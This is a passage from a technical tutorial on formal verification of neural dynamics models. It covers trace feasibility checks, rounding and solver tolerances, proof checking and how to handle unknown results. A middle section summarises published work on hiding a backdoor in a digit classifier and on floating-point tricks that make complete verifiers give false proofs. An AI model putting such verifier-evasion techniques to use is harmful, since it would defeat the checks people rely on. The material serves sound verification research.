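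Without known equations, a tool can use a relaxation of the network instead. If the relaxation has no solution, the trace is spurious. If it has one, the tool can run the real network from the solution's x₀. For the spurious trace P0→P1→P1→P1→P3, the MILP relaxation with loose bounds admitted a false run starting at 0.125. The real run from there is 0.125→0.25→0.5→1, which reaches P3 at step 3, where the trace requires P1. This version of the test still includes all k steps but needs no search over ReLU cases.

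### Why excluding single runs may never end

The termination proof fails when the states are continuous. For example, the witness runs for the feasible trace P0→P1→P1→P3 start between 0.1125 and 0.1375. Suppose the candidates start at 0.14, 0.13875, 0.138125 and so on, halving the distance to 0.1375 each time. The first three runs end at 0.88, 0.89 and 0.895, just short of P3. A tool that excludes only the failed starting state each time could continue forever without reaching a witness.

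Although a well-designed solver is unlikely to produce such a sequence, every order of candidates has the same problem on a spurious trace that the first check can't refute. All the starting states fail, and removing them one at a time never empties the cell. Splitting cells at the failed states doesn't guarantee progress either, because each split may cut off a thinner slice than the last. The tool has to exclude a whole neighbourhood of each failed run to make progress.

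Computers store states with finite precision, so the number of states is finite, and refinement must eventually end if every refinement separates at least two states. However, a single 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, and four such numbers have more than 10³⁸ combinations, so the guarantee has no practical value for states of this kind. It could be useful for learned models of systems with a few small integer variables.

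Even without a guarantee, running the network from one candidate takes so little time that a tool can always try it first.

### Checking fragments of the trace

A fragment is a stretch of consecutive cells from the trace. To check a fragment, a tool writes the usual query for those cells only and lets the run start anywhere in the first one. An arrow is a one-step fragment, and the whole trace is the longest fragment.

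If no run matches a fragment, every trace that contains the fragment is infeasible. For example, the earlier proof that no run visits P1 three times in a row rules out every trace with three consecutive P1s, and it needs only two copies of the network.

The idea comes from work on hybrid systems. Fehnker and colleagues based their 2005 work on the observation that checking fragments of a counterexample is often enough. In 2003, Clarke and colleagues had used reachable-set computations of varying complexity to refine their abstractions efficiently. Jiang, in *Reachability Analysis Of Linear Hybrid Automata*, applies fragment-based refinement to a class of hybrid systems, using discrete transition systems that contain no differential equations. Like a neural dynamics model, these transition systems move in separate steps.

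The table shows how many of the running example's 1,597 traces of horizon 10 remain as a tool checks longer fragments. The tool skips any fragment that contains one it has already refuted.

| Fragments checked | Queries | Copies of the network in each | Traces remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (the arrows) | 16 | 1 | 1,597 |
| Two steps | 26 | 2 | 254 |
| Three steps | 43 | 3 | 121 |
| Whole traces | 121 | 10 | 49 |

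The 49 traces in the last row are feasible. Of the 1,548 spurious ones, fragments of two steps refute 87% and fragments of up to three steps refute 95%. (A real CEGAR loop would stop much earlier, because the network already has an unsafe run at horizon 3.)

Short fragments also contain fewer combinations of ReLU cases. If each copy of the network has five unstable ReLUs, a ten-step query has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. The same trace has nine two-step fragments, each with up to 1,024 combinations. The loop can use a refuted fragment either to split cells or to block that sequence in later searches. Blocking the sequence leaves the cells unchanged, but the search has to keep track of the last few cells it visited. If every path from an initial cell to an unsafe one contains a refuted fragment, the network is safe, and the tool never needs a whole-path query.

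However, a trace can be spurious even if all its fragments are feasible, because the runs for overlapping fragments may not join into a single run, just as the runs for single steps may not.

The trace P0→P1→P2→P1→P2→P1→P3 is spurious. A run from P0 enters P1 between 0.2 and 0.4. The first pass through P2 returns it to P1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second returns it between 0.2 and 0.4. The next state is then at most 0.8, so the run can't reach P3.

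If the fragment leaves out P0, the run may start in the upper part of P1, and then it can reach P3. One such run is

0.40625 → 0.8125 → 0.375 → 0.75 → 0.5 → 1.

If the fragment leaves out P3 instead, the runs from P0 can follow it. Every shorter fragment of the trace is therefore feasible, and only a query with all six steps can refute the trace. Two more rounds through P2 and back give a ten-step trace with the same property, and adding further rounds gives arbitrarily long ones. With these cells, no fixed fragment length suffices to refute every spurious trace, so the tool must either split the cells or check some traces as a whole.

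## How far can a feasible or spurious verdict be trusted?

The query assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers and networks round their results. A solver can therefore report a witness run that the network doesn't follow, or call a trace spurious when the network can follow it. Checking a feasible verdict takes little more than rerunning the network, but checking a spurious one requires a proof in which every bound allows for rounding. Even a correct verdict applies only to the learned model, which may differ from the system it was trained to imitate.

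### What a solver accepts as a solution

MILP solvers tolerate small violations of each constraint, because rounding errors would otherwise make them reject true solutions. Suppose the tolerance is one millionth, and the unsafe cell of the running example begins at 0.8000005 instead of 0.9. The trace P0→P1→P3 is still spurious, since x₂ is at most 0.8. But the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 miss the unsafe cell by half a millionth, which is within the tolerance, so the solver may report them as a witness run.

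The solver also applies a tolerance to the binary variables, so it may accept, for example, a = 0.00001 as 0. The constraint y ≤ u·a, which should force an inactive ReLU's output to 0, then lets y reach 0.00001u. This limit is 0.000004 with cell P1's bound of u = 0.4, but 0.1 with a loose bound of 10,000. Tight bounds therefore keep these errors small as well as speeding up the search.

As with dReal's δ, these errors can grow from step to step. Each step in the running example can double them, so if the links between states are violated by one millionth, the errors can add up to about 0.001 after ten steps and to more than the whole range of states after twenty. The last states in the solver's list may then be far from those in the run that starts at its x₀.

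Tolerances mostly cause false "yes" answers. A tool can give a false "no" if it rounds a bound the wrong way. For example, if a ReLU's input can reach 0.0000001 and the tool rounds this bound to 0, it treats the ReLU as always inactive and never examines the active case, which may contain the only witness run.

### Rerunning the witness

To validate a "yes", a tool should trust as little of the solver's output as possible:

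1. Keep x₀ and the inputs u₀, …, uₖ₋₁, and discard every other value.
2. Round them to the number format that the network uses, and check that they still lie in the initial set and the allowed input set.
3. Run the actual network for k steps, not the solver's encoding of it.
4. Test every state against its cell, and the last state against the unsafe set, with no tolerance.

VNN-COMP adopted a similar rule. Tools had to submit both the input and the network's output for each counterexample, but some outputs were missing or wrong. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organizers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with onnxruntime. If a run fails when it is recomputed, the solver's "yes" does not prove that the trace is feasible, as with dReal's δ-satisfiable answers.

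A witness that passes may still lie on the edge of a cell, where running the model on a different processor could move it outside. To find a safer witness, a tool can add a variable m for the margin, require every state to lie at least m inside its cell, and maximise m. For P0→P1→P1→P3, the run 0.125→0.25→0.5→1 has no margin because it ends on the edge of P3. The best run is 0.13125→0.2625→0.525→0.95, with a margin of 0.05. The tool should report the margin with the verdict. A trace may be feasible even if no run has the required margin.

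With a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ per step, the error after three steps is at most 7 × 10⁻⁷, far below that margin. After twenty steps it can exceed 0.1. P3 is only 0.1 wide, so no witness could have a margin as large as the worst-case error.

### Which arithmetic counts as the model?

A network file lists the weights but usually doesn't specify the order in which a processor adds numbers, and that order affects the result in floating point. Most verification work assumes exact arithmetic. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that verification should cover the network as it runs in practice, with rounding and any order of operations the hardware may use.

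The choice can reverse a verdict. For example, one 33-step trace starts in P0, goes through P1→P1→P2 ten times, and ends with P1→P1→P3. A run that starts about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1/7 follows this trace in both exact arithmetic and double precision (64-bit numbers).

In single precision (32-bit numbers), the trace is spurious. A witness would have to start between 0.1 and 0.2, where every single-precision number is a multiple of 2⁻²⁷. The network computes each step exactly for these numbers, and each step halves the denominator. After 27 steps, the state is therefore 0 or 1, but the trace requires it to be in P2, which contains neither.

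Preparing a network for a solver can also change its rounding. Suppose an input x is a position near 4,000,000 metres, and the model subtracts 4,000,000 before multiplying by 3. Folding the subtraction into the weights, as described earlier, gives 3x − 12,000,000. In single precision, at x = 4,000,000.25, the original gives 0.75, but the folded version gives 1 because it rounds 3x to 12,000,001.

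People should decide before the check whether "the model" means exact arithmetic with the stored weights or a particular program on particular hardware. Otherwise, they can blame the arithmetic for any verdict they dislike. If they choose exact arithmetic, an ordinary floating-point rerun is not quite a proof. The tool can instead rerun the witness with fractions, since every stored weight is a fraction, or with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact values.

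### False proofs from complete verifiers

Zombori and colleagues built a small network to fool MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses MILP. For some inputs, one neuron computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The answer should be 1, but double precision rounds ω + 1 to ω, so adding the terms in the order ω + 1 − ω gives 0. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver may add it earlier, and the output then appears to be the same for every input.

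Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of parameters with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every query had a solution, but all three solvers reported every query as infeasible. They then used the same trick to hide a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Brightening one corner pixel changed the network's answer, so an attacker could cause an error on every test image. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could do this for only 4.38% of the images, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

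Changing each weight by up to one part in a billion disrupted the cancellation without affecting accuracy. The change disabled the backdoor in about half of the modified networks. In one network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. As with pruning, however, a result for the modified network applies only if people deploy that network.

An ordinary trained model is unlikely to contain weights of 2⁵⁴. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found verification errors for trained networks without altering the networks. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then found the allowed change that came closest to altering it, and added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. They repeated this for 32 images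 from each of two datasets, using five ways of computing the same network. The table shows how often they found an image that the verifier had ruled out.

| Implementation | Handwritten digits, out of 32 | Small colour photos, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
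| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In total, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

These cases were deliberately close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", so they don't indicate how often an ordinary query fails. But a CEGAR loop may produce such cases itself, because it cuts cells to separate states that runs reach from states they don't. In the running example, runs from P0 reach at most 0.4 in one step, and the states that lead to P3 begin at 0.45. A cut at 0.4 would make an arrow in the graph depend on a single state, while the earlier cut at 0.42 leaves some room on both sides.

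Looser methods can be safer near the boundary. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its relaxation error was larger than the rounding error, so it left the close cases undecided. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN gave a wrong verdict.

### Rounding every bound outward

A tool can prevent false "no" answers by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Each computed interval then contains the exact value, so an empty intersection with a cell is a real contradiction. The tool has to round this way throughout, including when it computes the bounds for a MILP. Jia and Rinard warn that proving a property for a slightly larger set of inputs does not replace this rounding, because an unsound solver gives no guarantee for the larger set either.

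Rounding outward also makes a solver's multipliers safe to use. The earlier refutation of P0→P1→P3 gave the equation x₁ = 2x₀ − y₁ a weight of 2. Suppose the solver returns 1.999. The sum of the constraints no longer cancels exactly, and gives

x₂ = 3.998x₀ + 0.001x₁ − 1.999y₁ − y₂.

Since x₀ is at most 0.2, x₁ is at most 0.6, and neither y can be negative, x₂ is at most 0.8002. That is still below 0.9, so the trace is spurious. Any multipliers with the right signs give a valid bound as long as the tool computes the sum safely, and poorly chosen multipliers only loosen the bound. The cells help by limiting the leftover terms.

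*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, a solver that applies outward rounding on a graphics processor. JET narrows intervals forward and backward through the network, splits the input box, and tests the midpoint of each piece. It returns "no" only after ruling out every piece. It returns "unknown" if a piece becomes narrower than 10⁻⁶ without being decided and it finds no counterexample elsewhere.

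Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine queries about networks with one hidden layer. They turned off the attacks that some tools run first and allowed five minutes per query. On two queries, JET, NeuralSAT and Marabou found counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU reported that none existed. Tsao and Talbot attribute the disagreement to rounding, though the experiment doesn't rule out other bugs.

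In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this set of queries, but there it could run an attack first. If the attack finds a counterexample, the tool never reaches the proof stage, where it might have produced a faulty proof. Attacks may provide less protection on long traces, where gradient search is weaker.

Soundness also made the tools slow. JET timed out on the other seven queries. PyRAT rounds outward only when it runs on a CPU, and that version decided one of nine queries.

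### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also output its proof so that a simpler program can check it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this feature to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof is a tree of the solver's case splits, and each leaf contains multipliers like those described earlier.

The checker confirms that the root matches the original query, that each split covers both cases, and that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction. Some of Marabou's bounds come from rules about ReLUs instead of sums of equations, so the checker also tests each of those bounds against a fixed list of rules. The checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

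Marabou returned "no" for 113 of 180 queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the query. The checker accepted the whole proof for 97 queries. In the other 16, it rejected 77 leaves out of more than 1.46 million. Isac and colleagues passed those leaves to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each one in under 20 seconds, so all 113 "no" answers were right even though 16 of the proofs had errors.

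The proofs didn't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which ran before proof recording started. Unrolling leaves a similar gap in a trace check, because a tool that links two copies of the network incorrectly can still produce a valid proof about the wrong query. The checker should therefore build the query itself from the network file and the list of cells.

The checker may contain errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves, in the theorem prover Imandra, that if its checker accepts a proof that a query has no solution, the query has none.

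Proof size is a harder problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so long traces may need very large proofs. A proof for a short fragment may be much smaller. Either proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it applies to a deployed program only if the query also accounts for that program's rounding.

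If a verifier can't produce proofs, people can still test it on queries with known answers. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that ordinary benchmarks often lack these, so a verifier's false claim that no counterexample exists can go unnoticed if no other tool finds one. It offers a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. People can easily make such tests for traces by running the network from a random initial state, recording the cells it visits, and giving the checker that sequence. The trace is feasible by construction, so a checker that calls it spurious has a bug.

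### From the model to the real system

A verdict can be correct for the neural dynamics model but wrong for the physical system. Sidrane and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that replaced a system's equations with a data-driven model, including the 2018 pendulum experiments by Akintunde and colleagues. Proving that such a model has no counterexample doesn't prove that the original system has none.

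The proof does carry over if the query includes a bound on the model's error. Let F(x, u) be the true next state, and suppose that F and f differ by at most ε for every state in the trace's cells and every allowed input. The query then replaces each link between steps with

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) + eᵢ, where −ε ≤ eᵢ ≤ ε, for i = 0, …, k−1.

The error eᵢ is a separate free variable at each step, and each state variable can have its own ε. The new constraints are linear and add no ReLUs, but the solver has more runs to exclude. Every run of the real system satisfies these constraints, so if the query has no solution, the real system can't follow the trace either. If ε also includes a proven bound on rounding, the same query covers the deployed network.

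For P0→P1→P3, x₁ is now at most 0.4 + ε, and x₂ is at most 0.8 + 3ε. The trace remains spurious if ε is below 1/30. With ε = 0.04, the query has the solution 0.2→0.44→0.92, so the real system may reach the unsafe cell even though the model can't.

The graph needs the same allowance, with an arrow from A to B whenever some state in A can reach B within an error of ε. Otherwise, the real system may take a path that the search leaves out, so a verdict that the whole network is safe wouldn't guarantee that the real system is safe.

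A "yes" to the new query is weaker, because the solver chooses the errors as well as the starting state. It shows only that *some* errors within the bound would lead to the unsafe cell. Showing that the real system follows the trace requires a single starting state and sequence of inputs that work for *every* possible error. A tool can test this by starting from one witness, widening the reachable set by ε at each step, and checking that the set stays inside the trace's cells.

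For example, the witness that starts at 0.13125 has a margin of 0.05. After three steps, the error is at most 7ε, so the real system also follows P0→P1→P1→P3 if ε is at most 0.007.

The remaining difficulty is finding ε. If people know the system's equations, they can enclose them between piecewise-linear bounds, as Sidrane and colleagues do, and use a verifier to bound the distance to f. If they have only measurements, the largest error on a test set isn't enough, because the error may be larger between the measured states. Suppose that F and f change by at most L_F and L_f times the distance between two states. If x is within r of a measured state x′, then

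|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ |F(x′) − f(x′)| + (L_F + L_f)r.

If L_f and L_F are both 2, measurements are taken every 0.002, and the largest measured error is 0.002, then ε is 0.006. Covering the interval [0, 1] at this spacing takes about 500 measurements, and covering the same range in four state variables would take more than 60 billion. A verifier can compute L_f from the network, but L_F has to come from knowledge of the physical system, because no finite set of measurements can establish it.

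## What should be done when the check returns unknown?

The right next step after an "unknown" result depends on why the check stopped. Some checks need more time, some need a tighter method, and a few remain unresolved however long the tool splits and searches. The CEGAR loop must still decide how to handle the trace, and a bad choice can make a later "safe" verdict wrong.

### Why the check stopped

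The solver may have run out of time or memory. The cases it has ruled out stay ruled out, so a tool that saves them can resume the search later.

Posing the same query differently can also help. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that slight differences in an SMT solver's input can greatly change its running time. The paper's tool, CEGARETTE-NN, abstracts the property as well as the network, which produces fewer spurious counterexamples. It finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for an older tool that used the same verifier.

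A method can also finish without a definite answer because its bounds overlap every cell, and rerunning it gives the same bounds. In the OVERT pendulum experiments, more time might have helped dReal, which reached the time limit, but not NNV, which finished with sets that were too loose.

Very loose sets can stop containing the true states. Sidrane and colleagues report that NNV's sets no longer seemed to contain them from step 21, and had shrunk to lines by steps 24 and 25. The sets had grown to a size of about a million, so numerical errors were the likely cause. Such errors could make a set miss the unsafe cell, which would look like a proof that the trace is infeasible. Intersecting the sets with the trace's cells at every step keeps them from growing this large.

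Sometimes the solver returns a solution, but the real run from the same x₀ doesn't follow the trace. The tool should then find the first step at which the two differ. In the earlier false run for P0→P1→P1→P1→P3, they first differ after the third step, so the tool should first split the subtracted ReLU in the third copy of the network.

Elboher and colleagues use a similar comparison for merged neurons. They run the original network on the false counterexample and look for a neuron whose value and weights differ a lot from those of the merged neuron that replaced it. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the same false counterexample can survive a refinement step in their method, so the tool has to test it again.

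Finally, the trace may be feasible only at the edge of a cell, or infeasible by less than the rounding error, so the verdict depends on the tolerance. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the same answers twice, first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of one millionth. The number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

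### Which unknowns more work will settle

For a starting state x₀, let g(x₀) be the largest distance by which any state on its run misses its cell:

g(x₀) = max over i of dist(xᵢ, Cᵢ).

Here the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. As before, C₀ contains only initial states and Cₖ only unsafe ones. If f is deterministic and continuous and the cells are closed and bounded, g has a minimum over the initial cell. This minimum, the trace's smallest miss, is zero if the trace has a witness run and positive if it is spurious.

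For P0→P1→P3, the smallest miss is 0.1, on the run 0.2→0.4→0.8. For P0→P1→P1→P1→P3, the smallest miss is 1/18 (about 0.056). The run that achieves it starts near 0.072 and misses both P1 at step 1 and P3 at step 4 by that amount.

The cells have to be closed. If the unsafe cell contained every state above 0.8 but not 0.8 itself, P0→P1→P3 would still be spurious, but the run from 0.2 would end at 0.8, so the smallest miss would be zero.

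Suppose that a tool keeps splitting the initial cell, and that its bounds converge, meaning that they approach the true values as the pieces shrink. Interval bounds do this, even though they are loose on large boxes. On a spurious trace, every start misses some cell by at least the smallest miss. Once the pieces are small enough, the bounds for each piece also miss a cell, and the splitting ends with a proof. (With rounding, this works only if the smallest miss is larger than the accumulated error.)

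Splitting also eventually confirms that a feasible trace is feasible, provided the witness starts fill a region and the tool runs the network from the midpoint of each piece. For P0→P1→P1→P3, the witness starts fill an interval 0.025 wide. Three rounds of halving cut P0 into pieces of that width, so by then one of the midpoints is a witness.

The remaining case is a trace that is feasible only at isolated points. Suppose the unsafe cell begins at exactly 0.8. The trace P0→P1→P3 then has one witness run, 0.2→0.4→0.8. Each time the tool halves the piece that ends at 0.2, it can refute the left half but not the right. After 18 halvings, the remaining piece is less than a millionth wide, but its midpoint still isn't a witness. Testing the ends of each piece would find this witness, but in general an isolated witness can lie anywhere.

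For a ReLU network, splitting each neuron into its active and inactive cases determines whether even such a trace is feasible, because there are finitely many cases. Here a single linear program finds x₀ = 0.2. The solver has to use exact fractions, because an ordinary solver's tolerance is larger than the differences that matter.

Smooth activations don't allow this. One option is to run a δ-complete solver such as dReal with smaller and smaller δ, as *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) suggests for proving theorems. If the trace is spurious, a small enough δ gives "unsatisfiable", but if it is feasible only at an edge, every δ gives "δ-satisfiable".

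According to the same paper, that answer is useful for safety checks because the user can choose δ to match the errors the system has to tolerate. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies this approach in a tool called dReach.

The same reasoning applies to neural dynamics models, which differ from the real system anyway. If the query allows a model error of 0.001 per step, the edge trace has solutions that start anywhere from 0.19925 to 0.2, so it is no longer an edge case, though another trace may become one.

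### How many pieces splitting can take

Suppose that f increases the distance between two states by at most a factor of L, with L ≥ 1. If a run misses cell i by a distance d, every run that starts less than d/Lⁱ from the same starting state also misses that cell. Each failed run therefore rules out a neighbourhood of starting states.

In the running example, L = 2. For P0→P1→P3, the run from 0.1 ends at 0.4 and misses P3 by 0.5. This rules out every start within 0.5/4 = 0.125 of it, which covers all of P0, so one run proves the trace spurious. The trace P0→P1→P1→P1→P3 takes three:

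| Start of the run | Cell it misses | Starts ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P1 at step 1, by 0.2 | below 0.1 |
| 0.125 | P3 at step 4, by 0.9 | between 0.06875 and 0.18125 |
| 0.2 | P1 at step 2, by 0.2 | above 0.15 |

A failed gradient search proves nothing by itself, but its runs can be part of a proof if the tool has a proven value of L.

That value can be hard to get. Multiplying the sizes of the weights, a common quick method, gives L = 6 for this network instead of 2. With L = 6, the run from 0.125 rules out only the starts within about 0.002 of that point.

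In the worst case, the tool needs pieces with a half-width just below m/Lᵏ, where m is the smallest miss. If the initial cell has width w in each of n dimensions, that takes about (wLᵏ/2m)ⁿ pieces, so the number can grow like Lᵏⁿ. This formula gives 29 pieces for the four-step trace, though the three runs above were enough. With L = 2, ten steps and four state variables, the factor Lᵏⁿ is about a trillion. Free inputs add dimensions at every step. If L is at most 1, as in a model that pulls states together, the number of pieces doesn't grow with k in this way.

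Splitting a state in the middle of the trace can help, because fewer steps remain in which differences can grow. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that does this for systems with known equations and a neural controller. After a split, CLIPPER recomputes the later bounds separately for each piece. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces each, this gave final sets with 1.4 to 1.7 times less volume than splitting only the initial set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

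A tool can also search for the smallest miss by adding a variable s, widening every cell after the first by s, and minimising s with a solver. If a MILP solver runs out of time, it can still return the best value it has found and a lower bound on the minimum. If the lower bound is positive, the trace is spurious. If the best value is zero and the run passes replay, the trace is feasible. Otherwise, the result is still unknown, but the smallest miss lies between the two values.

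Sidrane and colleagues use the same kind of bound to keep their reachable sets valid. The tool must compute its ReLU bounds on the widened cells. Minimising usually takes longer than answering a yes-or-no query, so this version makes most sense after an ordinary query has timed out.

### What the loop can do with an undecided trace

A CEGAR loop has four options. They differ mainly in their effect on later verdicts:

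| What the loop does | Effect on an "unsafe" verdict | Effect on a later "safe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the trace as real | May be a false alarm | None, because the loop stops |
| Refines as if the trace were spurious | Still needs a witness run | Stays sound, but the loop may never end |
| Sets the trace aside and looks for another | Still needs a witness run | Has to wait until the trace is resolved |
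| Deletes the trace | Still needs a witness run | Unsound |

*Reporting* the trace as real is cautious and may suit a final review before deployment, where people would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a danger. But coarse cells produce many spurious traces, so a loop that reports every unknown would often stop at the first trace that is hard to check.

*Refining* is sound because splitting a cell keeps every run in the graph. If the check of P0→P1→P1→P3 returns "unknown" and the tool cuts P1 at 0.5, the unsafe run 0.125→0.25→0.5→1 stays in the graph, in a trace through the lower and then the upper part of P1. The new trace is easier to check because each copy of the network is linear on its cell.

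The tool can't use the usual rule for choosing where to cut because it hasn't identified which states are dead ends. It can instead cut where ReLUs switch, or between a solver's false state and the real one. Policy predicate abstraction also refines without fully checking the path, but its proof that the loop ends relies on there being finitely many states.

Loops that merge neurons can fall back on the original network. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) argues that such a loop has to end because enough refinement restores that network, which the verifier can then check directly. Cells of continuous states can always be split further, so they have no final refinement to check. If a trace is real but the check can never confirm it, some version of it remains after every split, and the loop may never end.

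*Setting the trace aside* works well while other traces remain. If one of them has a witness run, the network is unsafe and the undecided trace no longer matters. If none does, the loop can report only that the network is safe except possibly along the traces it set aside. The loop should block only the exact sequence of cells in the undecided trace, since removing an arrow may also remove many other traces. A graph with cycles has infinitely many traces, so the loop may keep setting traces aside forever unless it also limits the horizon or refines the abstraction.

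Deleting the trace after an unknown result can produce a false proof. In the running example, the only way into P3 from another cell is the arrow P1→P3, so a loop that removed this arrow would declare an unsafe network safe. Removing only the sequence P0→P1→P1→P3 would do less harm here because the loop could still find the run 0.0625→0.125→0.25→0.5→1, but another network might have no second route.

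SobolBox, a 2025 competition entrant, illustrates the risk. It samples inputs and can report that no counterexample exists without proving it. Its developers call these answers "high-confidence but unsound". With no tolerance, Kaulen and colleagues counted 1,122 of these answers as correct, and 55 of the tool's results as wrong or missing a counterexample. With a tolerance of one millionth, the counts were 740 and 437. Even guesses that are right 95% of the time aren't good enough for a CEGAR loop. If a loop deletes 20 traces on such guesses, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 deletions are right is about 36%.

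It seems best by default to set aside traces whose check returns unknown and refine the abstraction only once no other traces remain. This keeps every verdict sound and avoids adding cells until the loop can't continue without them.

### How published tools handle timeouts and inconclusive answers

The branch-and-bound algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) has a time limit and returns "Unknown" if undecided subproblems remain when it stops.

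*BernBRS* (2026), a method for backward reachability, limits the number of pieces instead of the running time, which makes its stopping point depend less on the speed of the machine. It processes the pieces with the largest estimated volume first, so those left at the end tend to be small.

A "timeout" result means little without the time limit, because limits vary widely. The competition allows about two minutes per query on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, although some of those queries originally took days. It allows only 20 seconds per query on its text classifiers. An overnight run may still decide a query that no tool decides in the competition.

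Tools also differ in how much information they give about an undecided case. Akinwande and colleagues state that an inconclusive result doesn't imply that the system is unsafe, but their results table uses one symbol for both errors and imprecise bounds. CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark instances. None of the five tools in the comparison solved the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues also sampled runs to identify false properties, which distinguishes real violations from failed proofs.

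OVERT's published algorithm for feasibility queries returns only whether the property holds, so "false" can mean either a real violation or a solution that satisfies the bounds but not the actual dynamics. The braking study by Cai and colleagues is clearer because they count undecided cells separately from those that simulations showed to be unsafe.

Some tools switch methods when a check is inconclusive. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and then exact analysis where possible, until it has a proof or reaches the time limit. CLIPPER starts with a box for each step and calculates bounds across several steps only where the boxes fail.

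### An order of attack

The following schedule combines the methods from earlier sections and spends at most ten minutes on a single trace. This combination is untested, and the right time limits will depend on the model.

1. **Bounds, 10 seconds.** Tighten the cells forward and backward, then compute linear bounds over all the steps together. If the bounds miss a cell, the trace is spurious. Otherwise, save the tightened cells and the list of stable ReLUs.
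2. **Gradient search, 20 seconds.** Start from the tightened cells and replay each promising run through the real network. If a run follows the trace, it is feasible. Otherwise, save the run with the smallest miss.
3. **Exact solving of growing prefixes, 5 minutes.** Allow at most one minute for each prefix. If one is infeasible, the trace is spurious. If one times out, go straight to the whole trace, because the later cells add constraints that may make it easier to refute. Replay any solution.
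4. **Splitting, 4.5 minutes.** Split the initial cell or a state in the middle, starting with the largest piece, and run the network from the midpoint of each piece of the initial cell. If the bounds exclude every piece, the trace is spurious.
5. **Stop and report "unknown".** Set the trace aside, and save the evidence so that a later attempt can use it.

NNV and α,β-CROWN search for counterexamples before they compute bounds. The schedule computes bounds first because a coarse graph, like the one in the running example, can contain far more spurious traces than feasible ones. After the loop has refined its cells many times, a larger share of the remaining traces may be feasible, and searching first may save time.

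The reason the check returned unknown can also change what the tool should try first. If a solution failed replay, the tool should tighten the bounds at the step where the runs differ before it splits anything else. If the smallest miss found so far is about as large as the rounding error, more splitting is unlikely to help, and the tool should switch to exact fractions or to a stated tolerance.

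Each time the loop returns to a trace it set aside, it can double the time limit. All the attempts together then take less than twice as long as the last one. If splitting can settle the trace, some attempt will eventually be long enough, though the time needed may be far beyond any practical limit.

A report of an unknown result should give the cause, the time limit and the tolerance, so that others can tell whether a longer run might help. It should also include the longest prefix with a witness run, the run with the smallest miss, any proven lower bound on that miss, and the pieces of the initial cell that remain. The share of the cell excluded is not the probability that the trace is spurious. In the edge example, splitting excluded 99.9996% of P0, but the trace was feasible.
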